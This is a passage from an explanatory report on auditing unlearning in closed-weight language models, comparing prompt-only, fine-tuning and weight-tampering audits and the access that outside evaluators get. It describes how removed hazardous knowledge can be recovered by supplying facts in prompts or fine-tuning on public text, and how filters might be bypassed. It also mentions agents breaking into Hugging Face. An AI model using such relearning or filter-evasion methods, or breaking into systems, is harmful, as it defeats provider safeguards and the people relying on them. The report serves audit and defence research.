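European data protection law comes closer to matching the test to the attacker. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to ensure that countries apply the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, consistently. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish regulator, addressed when a model trained on personal data is anonymous. This matters because the GDPR does not apply to running a model if doing so involves no personal data.

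The EDPB says personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the provider or another person.

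This standard is weaker than Deeb and Roger's because it allows the weights to carry some trace of a person, provided nobody could recover it by reasonable means. Under the opinion, what counts as reasonable depends on objective factors, including the cost and time involved, the technology available and the context in which the provider releases the model, which includes any limits on who may use it. The EDPB lets regulators accept different levels of testing for a publicly available model, which unknown people may attack in unknown ways, and for an internal one that only employees can reach, so to that extent the law fits the test to the attacker.

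But the opinion also covers attackers who are not customers. The provider must assess the risk from "unintended third parties accessing the AI model", and regulators should consider whether such people could reasonably gain access, as well as unintended disclosure of the model. The evaluation should cover direct access to the model. The opinion lists the provider, which always has the weights, among those who might identify someone. It notes separately that controls on a model's outputs may make queries less revealing without affecting extraction by anyone with direct access.

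An API-only audit therefore assesses how likely someone is to obtain data through queries but does not test direct extraction. Even for queries, the evidence is limited, since the EDPB tells regulators that passing a test against well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. The EDPB's opinion concerns everyone in the training data, so it does not settle what a provider must show when it certifies the removal of one person's records. The opinion is guidance for national regulators, who decide each case on its facts.

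Regulators should ideally check the provider's threat model, its risk assessments and reports of who tested the model and how, among other documents. A provider of a closed-weight model could use these documents to argue for lighter testing on the grounds that attackers can act only through its service, but it would need evidence that outsiders are unlikely to reach the weights.

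## What customers of a closed-weight model can do to it

The argument's second premise is that attackers of a closed-weight model can act only through the provider's service. The protection this gives depends on what the service allows. Every customer can write prompts, and some can fine-tune certain models. No customer receives the weights, although researchers have recovered small parts of some models' weights from their outputs.

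### Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt

A customer may be able to get around unlearning without changing the model. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, pointed out that language models can use new information given in a prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. A customer who knows roughly what the provider removed can write it into the prompt and ask the model to reason from it.

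The paper's example is a model that knows three animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer forbids discussion of tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still understands cats, size and stripes, so a customer can define a tiger as a big, striped cat and then ask anything about tigers. The developer could prevent this by also removing stripes, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

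In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned model and X̂ the forbidden material. The claim is that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂),

which means that, with the right prompt, the unlearned model answers much as the original did. Better unlearning would not help, because the argument already assumes perfect removal. Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and the attack can only work as well as the model reasons, so it becomes more of a concern as models improve.

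Restoring removed knowledge through the prompt is a much greater concern for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Someone who types a stranger's birthday into a prompt learns nothing when the model repeats it, and Shumailov and colleagues leave privacy out of their argument. The danger is greatest when the missing information is short and easy to find but working out what follows from it is hard.

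A relearning audit would not count this as a failure, whatever access the auditor had. The customer has obtained a forbidden answer, but a model that was never taught the forbidden knowledge should do just as well with the same prompt, so the excess recovery is about zero. A provider that promises nobody can get certain knowledge from its service therefore needs defences besides unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues recommend filtering prompts and answers, but they expect filters to be imperfect because whether a question is harmful often depends on its context. They add that a refusal can help a malicious user by showing which ideas are dangerous.

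Prompts might also bring out knowledge that is still in the weights. Hu and colleagues suggested that related text in a prompt could bring back an unlearned model's knowledge in the way fine-tuning does, though they did not test this. Excess recovery would then be above zero, because a never-taught model has no such knowledge to bring out. Customers can try this with long prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 4 Neon handles about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and output combined, which is enough for several books.

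An auditor who could only prompt the model might adapt Deeb and Roger's test by putting some of the unlearned facts in the prompt and asking about the others. A high score would be evidence of hidden knowledge, but a low score would not rule it out, because prompting does not change the weights that may be suppressing the answers.

### Relearning through a fine-tuning service

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it is the closest a customer can get to a weight-level attack. Hu and colleagues described attackers who have either the weights or only a fine-tuning API, and who lack both the original model and the complete forget set. Some may use an API even for an open-weight model because it is too large to fine-tune on their own computers.

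In their 2024 experiments on hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts from two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. They picked 15 questions on the unlearned material, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge based on those articles, making sure that none directly answered a test question. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on these paragraphs and asked them 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 10.

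For a model unlearned by running training backwards on the forget set, the average grade rose from 1.27 to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning. On one question about influenza, Zephyr's grade fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after training on two public articles about flu. The grade measures how relevant an answer is to the question, so a fluent but wrong answer could also score well. The results are good evidence that the models had started discussing the subject again, but weaker evidence that their answers would help an attacker.

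Hu and colleagues also tested how closely the training text has to match the lost knowledge. They had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and then unlearn them. Training it on text that stopped at "Anthony" brought "Mark" back every time if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, and never if it had appeared once. Training on gibberish brought the name back 9% of the time, so a customer needs some idea of what the model used to know.

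The attacker with the weights had a clear advantage against RMU, which alters particular layers of the model. Relearning worked much better when the attacker knew which layer the developer had targeted. A customer would not normally know the layer, but someone with the weights could try each one in turn. Even so, the recovery was partial. Fine-tuning brought back the answers to multiple-choice questions but not the ability to complete sentences on the subject.

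More training did not always help the attack. In an experiment on invented authors, its success declined after 40 steps. A customer who saw only the final model might miss the best stopping point, but some services now prevent this. Google Cloud, for example, offers checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of tuning.

These experiments all used open-weight models, without a provider's defences in place. Hu and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Commercial services use similar techniques, so the training is a reasonable stand-in for what a customer can buy. But the experiments do not show how much of the recovered knowledge would get past such defences. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that prompt filters and guardrails might be enough to stop the attack.

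### The provider moves last

Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a typical division of labour. The customer supplies prompts and a reward function, a program that scores answers. Google's system generates answers to the prompts and scores them with the customer's function. It then adjusts an adapter, a small add-on to the model, to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, it deploys the tuned model to an address where the customer can send prompts.

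A provider that sells fine-tuning can therefore intervene at several points:

1. The customer submits training data or a reward function and chooses a few settings.
2. The provider can inspect the submission and refuse it.
3. The provider trains the model on its own computers.
4. The provider can test the tuned model for the forgotten knowledge and apply unlearning again.
5. The customer sends prompts, while the provider can filter and record both the prompts and the answers.
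6. The provider can withdraw the tuned model or close the account.

Someone who holds the weights faces none of these checks. The provider loses the chance to unlearn the knowledge again, the advantage Nathaniel Li pointed to in his reply to Arditi.

None of these defences is certain to work. Researchers have evaded the screening of training data, and customers are harder to monitor when they reach the model through another company. In November 2026 Google Cloud began letting resellers attach an anonymous identifier for each user to their requests, so that Google can trace a violation to one person without having to act against the reseller's whole project. Google evidently enforces its rules, but it may depend on the reseller to tell it which user broke them.

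Providers also may not intervene even when they can. A certificate that relies on any of these defences should name them, and an auditor should check that they are in place for ordinary customers.

### How K-FADE puts unlearning back

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether a provider could restore unlearning with little compute after a customer's fine-tuning. Its method, K-FADE, produces a weight change that the provider can store and add again later.

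Let θ be the model's weights and L(θ) a score that rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the forget set. K-FADE looks for a small change δ that raises L as much as possible while barely altering what the model does on the retain set. It measures the unwanted effect by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next word. For small changes,

KL divergence on the retain set ≈ ½ δᵀGδ,

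where G is a matrix that describes how strongly the weights, alone and in combination, affect the model's output on the retain set. If g is the direction in which L rises fastest, the best change for a given amount of disturbance is proportional to G⁻¹g. Multiplying by the inverse of G steers the change towards weights that matter to the forget set and to little else.

In a hypothetical model with only two weights, suppose that raising either weight suppresses the forget set equally well, but changing the first disturbs the retained material 100 times as much as changing the second. Running ordinary training backwards would move both weights by the same amount, while K-FADE would move the second 100 times as far as the first. If both methods changed the weights by the same total amount, K-FADE would suppress the forget set about 70% as much, with only a fiftieth of the disturbance.

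The full procedure is as follows:

1. Split the forget set into several equal parts.
2. Estimate G from the retain set and invert it, adding a small constant to keep the calculation stable.
3. Calculate g from one part of the forget set, and let r = G⁻¹g.
4. Replace θ with θ + αr/√(g·r), where α is the chosen step size. The square root scales the change so that every step disturbs the retained material by about the same amount.
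5. Return to the second step with the next part of the forget set.

G is too big to write out for a large model. With seven billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. K-FADE therefore uses an approximation called K-FAC, which handles each layer separately and replaces its portion of G with two much smaller matrices. One describes the layer's inputs, and the other describes how the layer's output affects the model's predictions. For a layer with 1,000 × 4,000 weights, this reduces the number of entries from 16 trillion to 17 million.

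McKinney and colleagues applied eight of these steps to Zephyr-7B, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, on a single processor. They compared the result with RMU:

| Measure | Original | RMU | K-FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology accuracy | 64.3% | 30.4% | 30.1% |
| WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | 44.7% | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| General knowledge accuracy | 58.4% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| KL divergence on ordinary instructions | 0 | 0.053 | 0.029 |

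The two methods suppressed the hazardous material equally well, but K-FADE changed the model's other behaviour little more than half as much. It still damaged the model's answers on harmless topics close to the hazardous material. For example, the model produced gibberish when asked how a virus enters a cell, which is ordinary school biology.

To store the update, the provider subtracts the original weights from the unlearned ones. After a customer's fine-tuning, it serves

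θ(served) = θ(fine-tuned) + [θ(unlearned) − θ(original)].

Suppose unlearning raised one weight from 2.0 to 2.1, and a customer trained the original model, which lowered the same weight to 1.9. The provider adds the stored difference of 0.1 and serves the model with that weight at 2.0. This takes one addition for each weight that unlearning changed, and the provider need not estimate G again.

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps, with eight passages per step, on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the hazardous forget set. This restored nearly all of the models' accuracy on WMDP biology. Wikipedia text alone was enough for models unlearned with RMU or another method, ELM. K-FADE was more resistant to the Wikipedia text, but fine-tuning on the biology papers undid it.

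Adding the stored update to the fine-tuned models lowered their accuracy on biology again, even for models trained directly on the forget set. K-FADE's update did this better than the updates from the other two methods. The paper plots the new scores without stating them, and says the update restored only some of the unlearning. A customer might therefore keep part of what the fine-tuning had brought back.

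This result is encouraging for providers, but it comes from a single test of one 7-billion-weight model at one learning rate, without the search over settings that Deeb and Roger ran. McKinney and colleagues also used ordinary datasets for the attack, whereas a customer who expected the provider to add the update might look for training that survives it. They offer no formal guarantee, and they say that K-FADE is not an effective defence against someone with the weights, because fine-tuning all of the weights can reverse it and the provider could not add the update again.

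A service that trains adapters could get the same effect without a separate step. A LoRA adapter adds its own numbers to the model's weights, so the provider could train it on the original model and attach it to the unlearned one, which gives the same sum as the formula. If the provider trained the adapter on the unlearned model instead, customers would be running a true relearning attack. To match customers' access, an auditor needs to know which of the two models the provider trains adapters on.

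### Which models customers can tune in December 2026

All of this requires the provider to sell fine-tuning, and OpenAI is about to stop. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 7 May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027 and can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

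For now, established OpenAI customers can still fine-tune models, but an auditor who opens an account today cannot. A customer who had restored forgotten knowledge before losing access to training could keep using the resulting model, and a new auditor could not repeat the attack. To match real attackers, an auditor would need as much access as any customer has, which OpenAI would have to grant specially.

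In October 2026 Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning, in which customers supply example answers, generally available for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. It added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Customers can also tune Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite by reinforcement learning, and can continue tuning a model they tuned earlier. The release notes up to 23 November mention no tuning for the Gemini 4 models, Google's newest.

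Amazon's cloud service also lets customers prompt some closed models that they can't fine-tune. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed several of Amazon's own closed models, from its Nova and Titan families, and one from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024. AWS's *Models at a glance* shows that Amazon sells access to much newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The fine-tuning list also included Meta's Llama models, but their weights are public, so an attacker can train them without Amazon's service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) announced that Amazon would offer reinforcement fine-tuning from December 2025, starting with Nova 2 Lite. Customers can use either fixed rules or another AI model to score the answers.

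Microsoft sells tuning of some older OpenAI models, and its service is probably shrinking too. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could train those two models until at least the end of September 2026. New customers had to sign up by 31 March. Training for the GPT-4.1 models was to end when Microsoft retired the base models, which it scheduled for 14 October 2026. If it kept to the schedule, customers can no longer train GPT-4.1, though for another year they can use versions they have already tuned. Training of GPT-4o may have ended as well.

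### When an auditor can only prompt

Google lists no tuning for Gemini 4 Neon, so an auditor with only the public's access to a model like this cannot train it and therefore cannot run a relearning test. The auditor can still question the model, try to jailbreak it and put related material in the prompt. In the formula for excess recovery, the access level *a* then allows only attacks made through prompts.

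A defender of matching audits to attackers' access could argue that if the public cannot train the model, relearning attacks are not a danger of the service, and thorough prompting may be enough to support a claim about the service. That is reasonable if the certificate does not cover the weights, but the provider should not then say the model passed a relearning audit. Prompting is also the test that a model is most likely to pass when its knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed.

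The answer also holds only until the provider opens tuning to customers. Google's security tool was already using Gemini 3.8 Flash by default in mid-October 2026, about five weeks before Google Cloud made tuning of that model generally available. An October audit matched to the access customers generally had would have used only prompts, so by late November it would have missed an attack that customers could carry out by paying for tuning. A provider that plans to offer tuning could avoid this by commissioning a relearning test through the new service before opening it, with the same screening and renewed unlearning that will apply to customers.

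## Whether an auditor needs more access than an attacker

The argument's third premise is that an auditor who uses a provider's service can find whatever attackers can find there. Both face the same filters and limits on training. But a single audit has to cover everyone who will attack the service for as long as people rely on the certificate. Together, those attackers have more accounts and time than any auditor, and some will use techniques invented after the audit.

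### One auditor against many attackers

Auditors often get very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with each of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can try familiar prompting methods but usually can't design new ones or repeat tests that went wrong. Investigators of actual failures may get no more time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

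The effect of a small budget is easy to calculate. Suppose that each attempt to get forbidden knowledge out of a service has the same chance *p* of success, and that attempts are independent, so that one failure says nothing about the next. Then

P(*n* attempts all fail) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an auditor who makes 500 attempts has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding nothing. Attackers who make 20,000 attempts can expect about 20 successes, and the chance that every attempt fails is roughly two in a billion. The most likely outcome is therefore that the audit finds nothing and an attack later succeeds, even though the auditor and the attackers used the same interface equally well.

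If all 500 of an auditor's attempts fail, the true success rate is probably below about 0.6%, because a higher rate would produce 500 straight failures less than 5% of the time. But at 0.6%, attackers would succeed about 120 times in 20,000 attempts. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Showing with 95% confidence that attackers have at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once in 20,000 attempts would take about 1.2 million failures in a row, 58 times as many attempts as the attackers make.

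These figures depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. In practice, 500 rewordings of one trick will tend to fail together. Suppose instead that one technique in 1,000 always works, the rest never do, and people make 100 attempts with each technique they try. The auditor then tries only five techniques and has a 99.5% chance of missing the one that works. The attackers try 200, which gives them about an 18% chance of finding it, so their success is no longer close to certain. A clean audit is also even weaker evidence than before. Attackers share what they learn, so once one succeeds, the rest can copy the method.

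### What an auditor can have that attackers lack

An auditor's attempts can be stronger than other people's. If an expert succeeds once in 100 attempts, ten times as often as others, the probability that 500 attempts all fail is only 0.7%. Information can provide that kind of advantage. An auditor checking a removal certificate could ask for the forget set, the original model and a description of the unlearning method. In Hu and colleagues' study, attackers had much more success against RMU when they knew which layer it had changed.

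Switching off the filters may help more. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past a provider's filters and one in ten of those draws the knowledge out of the model, which again makes one in 1,000 overall. With the filters off, about 50 of 500 attempts would succeed, and the auditor would soon know that the model still has the knowledge. Of another 500 attempts aimed only at the filters, at least one would almost certainly get through. The auditor could then multiply the two rates to estimate a risk that 500 attempts on the complete service would probably have missed. The estimate may be too high or too low, because a question disguised well enough to pass a filter may also confuse the model.

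Log-probabilities, the scores behind a model's choice of each word, reduce the number of attempts needed in a similar way. If a model would give the right one-word answer to a question once in 1,000 tries, an auditor who sees only its answers needs thousands of tries to notice, while one who sees the probabilities can read 0.001 from a single query. This saves the auditor from repeating a prompt but doesn't help them think of a better one.

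Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company that can't give evaluators more time could partly compensate with deeper access or more information. They do not think any of the three can fully replace another, since evaluators need time to use extra access, and some hidden behaviour is very hard to find by prompting, however much an evaluator knows about the training data.

Ordinary customers can't switch off the filters or ask for the original model. An auditor can therefore make up for a small budget only by having more access than attackers have, which the argument says an auditor doesn't need. Even with that access, the auditor knows only the techniques known at the time of the audit.

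### Testing beyond what attackers can do

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose testing models under attacks that change the weights or internal activity, even when real attackers could only write prompts. A model that withstands these harsher attacks will probably also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet. They are applying an idea from engineering, where buildings are designed to hold several times the expected weight because engineers cannot predict every load.

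To test the idea, they unlearned hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods, saving eight versions of the model at even intervals during each. They added one model that other researchers had already published, for a total of 65, and ran 11 attacks on every model. Five attacks added text to the question. Three of these found the text by automated search, including GCG, one used another language model to propose and revise it, and one used a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model itself: two disturbed its internal activity, one deleted the least important 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text or biology papers. Each attack had to work on biology questions in general, so that it could not succeed by pushing the model towards one particular answer.

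They also scored how well each method had worked before any attack:

unlearning score = (fall in hazardous-biology accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original hazardous-biology accuracy − accuracy from guessing).

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than chance on hazardous biology and has kept all of its general ability. RMU lowered hazardous-biology accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.06. The original model's hazardous-biology accuracy was 0.45 above chance, so RMU's score is (0.44 − 0.06) ÷ 0.45, or 0.84.

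The table gives results for the best version of each of four of the methods. ELM trains the model to behave as if it were ignorant of the subject. Representation rerouting pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards unrelated states. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Model | Unlearning score | WMDP biology accuracy before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
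|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting had the highest unlearning score. An auditor who tried only the five prompt attacks would have seen the model's accuracy rise by two points, while tampering raised it by 40 points. TAR resisted tampering best, but the TAR model could barely write fluent text, so its resistance is worth little.

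Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps, recovering more than 30 points from every method that left the model usable. They also list runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the 16-step figure may not apply to every result. Their shortest attack, a single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. They had no comparison model that had never been taught the hazardous material, so these gains are not strictly excess recovery, but one step on harmless text could hardly have taught a model that much hazardous biology.

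Fine-tuning also took less compute. GCG had to run the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times to find its added text, while by the paper's count a fine-tuning attack took 1 to 16 forward passes and as many backward passes. The texts differed in length, so this comparison of compute is rough, but an auditor with a week could clearly run many more fine-tuning attacks than GCG attacks.

Che and colleagues tested the safety margin directly by comparing the better of two kinds of fine-tuning, one adjusting all the weights and one using LoRA, with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which was closer to an attack an auditor had not foreseen because only the co-authors connected with the institute knew about it. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of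 the 65 models.

### How far the results carry over to customers

The result of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all but one of the models are snapshots from eight unlearning runs, and two snapshots of the same run will often respond to an attack in the same way. The results may be closer to eight independent observations than to 65. All the models derive from one 8-billion-weight Llama, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. When they repeated the comparison with nine versions of Llama, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts. Nine models were too few to show whether the success of one kind of attack predicted the success of the other.

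On five of the 65 models, the institute's prompts recovered more than fine-tuning did. In principle, the best attack on the weights recovers at least as much as the best prompt, but the attacks an auditor runs may not be the best ones. A careful auditor would therefore run prompt attacks as well as fine-tuning.

Even if fine-tuning on biology papers recovers at least as much knowledge as a prompt attack, it is a poor predictor of how much the prompt attack will recover. Of the eight methods, RMU allowed the second-smallest gain from tampering (31 points) but the second-largest from prompts (8 points). Representation rerouting allowed a larger gain from tampering (40 points) but only 2 points from prompts. An auditor who ranked these two methods by the tampering results would choose RMU, even though prompts recovered more from it. This may be because fine-tuning and prompting get at the knowledge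 in different ways.

Gentler tampering may better indicate what customers could do. The success of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, or of deleting some of the weights, correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks. The correlations were weaker, but still present, for the institute's private attack. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result that prompts would produce on each model from the results of four other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, a small but useful improvement. Tampering results on WMDP were poor predictors of scores on the institute's own biology test, so an auditor would have to measure the knowledge that the certificate covers.

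The prompt column in the table may also overstate what customers of a closed service can do. GCG and one of the other searches calculate which characters to change by working backwards through the model, which requires the weights. A customer could only reuse text found on another model, which might not work on the closed one. However, a large number of customers working for months might do better than the results in the table.

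A model that passes a weight-level test is therefore much less likely to fail against a new prompt. API testing alone could never show this for attacks that don't exist yet. A failed test is much weaker evidence about what customers can do, especially since nearly every method from 2024 and early 2025 would have failed. Newer methods, such as the best ones Xiao and colleagues tested, may do better. A provider whose model fails could still make a claim about its service, but that claim would depend on its filters and other controls, which the auditor would have to test separately. If the provider sells fine-tuning, the weight-level test is closer to what customers can do, though it still leaves out the provider's defences.

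### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two proposals from January 2026 describe how much outsiders should be able to see and do. Charnock and colleagues set out three access levels:

- **AL1:** Evaluators send prompts to several versions of the model, including one without training to refuse, read its reasoning and switch off its filters. They get at least 20 business days.
- **AL2:** Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on any data they like, with no screening, and see log-probabilities and the filters' responses.
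- **AL3:** Evaluators can also see and change the model's internal activity, choose what training tries to minimise and inspect the filters directly. They get more than 20 business days.

Even AL1 gives an evaluator far more access than a customer has, but it doesn't allow training the model, so a relearning audit needs at least AL2. AL2 allows the ordinary training that Deeb and Roger's test used, but an auditor would have to make sure the developer lets outsiders choose the learning rate and the number of passes. AL3 would also allow attacks on the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies, but had found no case of outside evaluators trying AL3 on a closed model. They also report that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends letting evaluators fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune, which would make the attacker's access the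 minimum for an auditor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four assurance levels cover the whole company as well as the model:

| Assurance level | Main access to the model | Duration | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Prompts to several versions, with filters on or off | Weeks to a few months | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, with every safeguard removable | Months | Early to mid-2026 |
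| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models | Several years | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Inspection of weights, training data and hardware by several teams | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all leading developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced of them. An AAL-1 audit can't detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out, such as knowledge hidden by unlearning. An AAL-2 auditor may be able to run a relearning test, depending on which definition of grey-box access the contract follows.

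At the two lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate deception. Giving an auditor the same access as outside attackers does not address deception by the provider. A provider that wants a certificate might show the auditor a different model from the one it serves, and customers would not notice. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to confirm that the two models are the same.

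*Frontier AI Auditing* also addresses attackers' advantage in time. It recommends that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and with new checks after a release or a serious incident. For a removal certificate, it would be sensible to test again when someone finds a new way of drawing out hidden knowledge. Attackers could still use the new method before the auditor caught up.

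### What the European code asks for

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the groups that drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Appendix 3.2 contains a rule about matching tests to the people who might misuse a model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, uses the phrase "capabilities of potential misuse actors" in its summary of the appendix.

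What attackers can do depends on their patience, money and skill as well as the interface they use. A small audit team that has to match all of those within a few weeks will probably need privileges that no customer has. The examples in the summary fit this reading, since they include adjusting rate limits and how much computation a model uses to answer, neither of which customers can set freely. The rule also requires methods that minimize the risk of missing a capability.

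The code also provides for outside evaluators to have much more access than a customer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies must use qualified independent evaluators unless they can't find any after reasonable efforts or the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe. The examples of adequate access include access to the model's internal activity, the gradients used in training and the version with the fewest safety measures. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators must check whether safeguards hold up under attack, and that under the code at least 20 business days is appropriate for an evaluation in most cases.

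How much of this a company must provide is debatable. Charnock and colleagues place full access to gradients at AL3, beyond what they consider the current state of the art, and believe that the code requires only AL1 at minimum. But the Institute's summary lists gradients as an example of adequate access. An evaluator who wanted to run a relearning test could cite the summary, but a company that preferred to allow only prompts could reply that gradients are just an example.

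*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that companies don't have to sign the code and may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information or access to a model, or to recall it, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The code's evaluations also concern large-scale dangers, so they would be relevant to a certificate about hazardous biology but hardly to one about a single person's records.

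### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading developers gave outsiders much more than a customer's access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. NDTV reports in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

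The arrangement still leaves gaps that would matter for a relearning audit. METR may not see the model's architecture, so its staff might need help from Anthropic's engineers to run attacks that target particular layers. NDTV describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, is currently in the lowest, where evaluators have a narrow task and need approval to publish. Its limited access matters because much unlearning research concerns hazardous biology, and SecureBio is the organisation best placed to judge whether recovered answers are dangerous.

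OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on the company's premises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the resources on offer include source code, training data and models saved at different points in training, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

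None of these projects is an audit of unlearning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can query versions of a model saved during training. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo the "tools and compute" for independent testing, which might not include permission to fine-tune. A relearning auditor should have that permission in writing, particularly at OpenAI, where new customers can no longer buy fine-tuning.

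Critics say that OpenAI has given assessors less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Talking to staff matters less for a relearning audit than for Apollo's work, because the audit's main evidence is a set of scores. But OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. If it applied the same terms to a relearning audit, it could refuse access to the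 original model, leaving the auditor with nothing to compare the unlearned model to.

### Training a model without taking the weights away

Charnock and colleagues describe two ways to give evaluators deep access while the weights stay with the developer. Evaluators can work through a special interface to the developer's servers, or they can work on site. Either would be enough for a test like Deeb and Roger's, which could run as follows:

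1. The auditor writes or selects questions about the forgotten material, divides them at random, and keeps the test questions secret.
2. The developer loads the unlearned model and the original onto machines cut off from its other systems, and the auditor checks that the unlearned model matches the one customers use.
3. The auditor submits the training questions with a list of settings, such as learning rates and numbers of passes.
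4. The developer's machines train a separate copy of each model for every setting and save it after each pass.
5. The auditor puts the test questions to every saved copy and records the scores.
6. The developer deletes the copies and gives the auditor the training logs.

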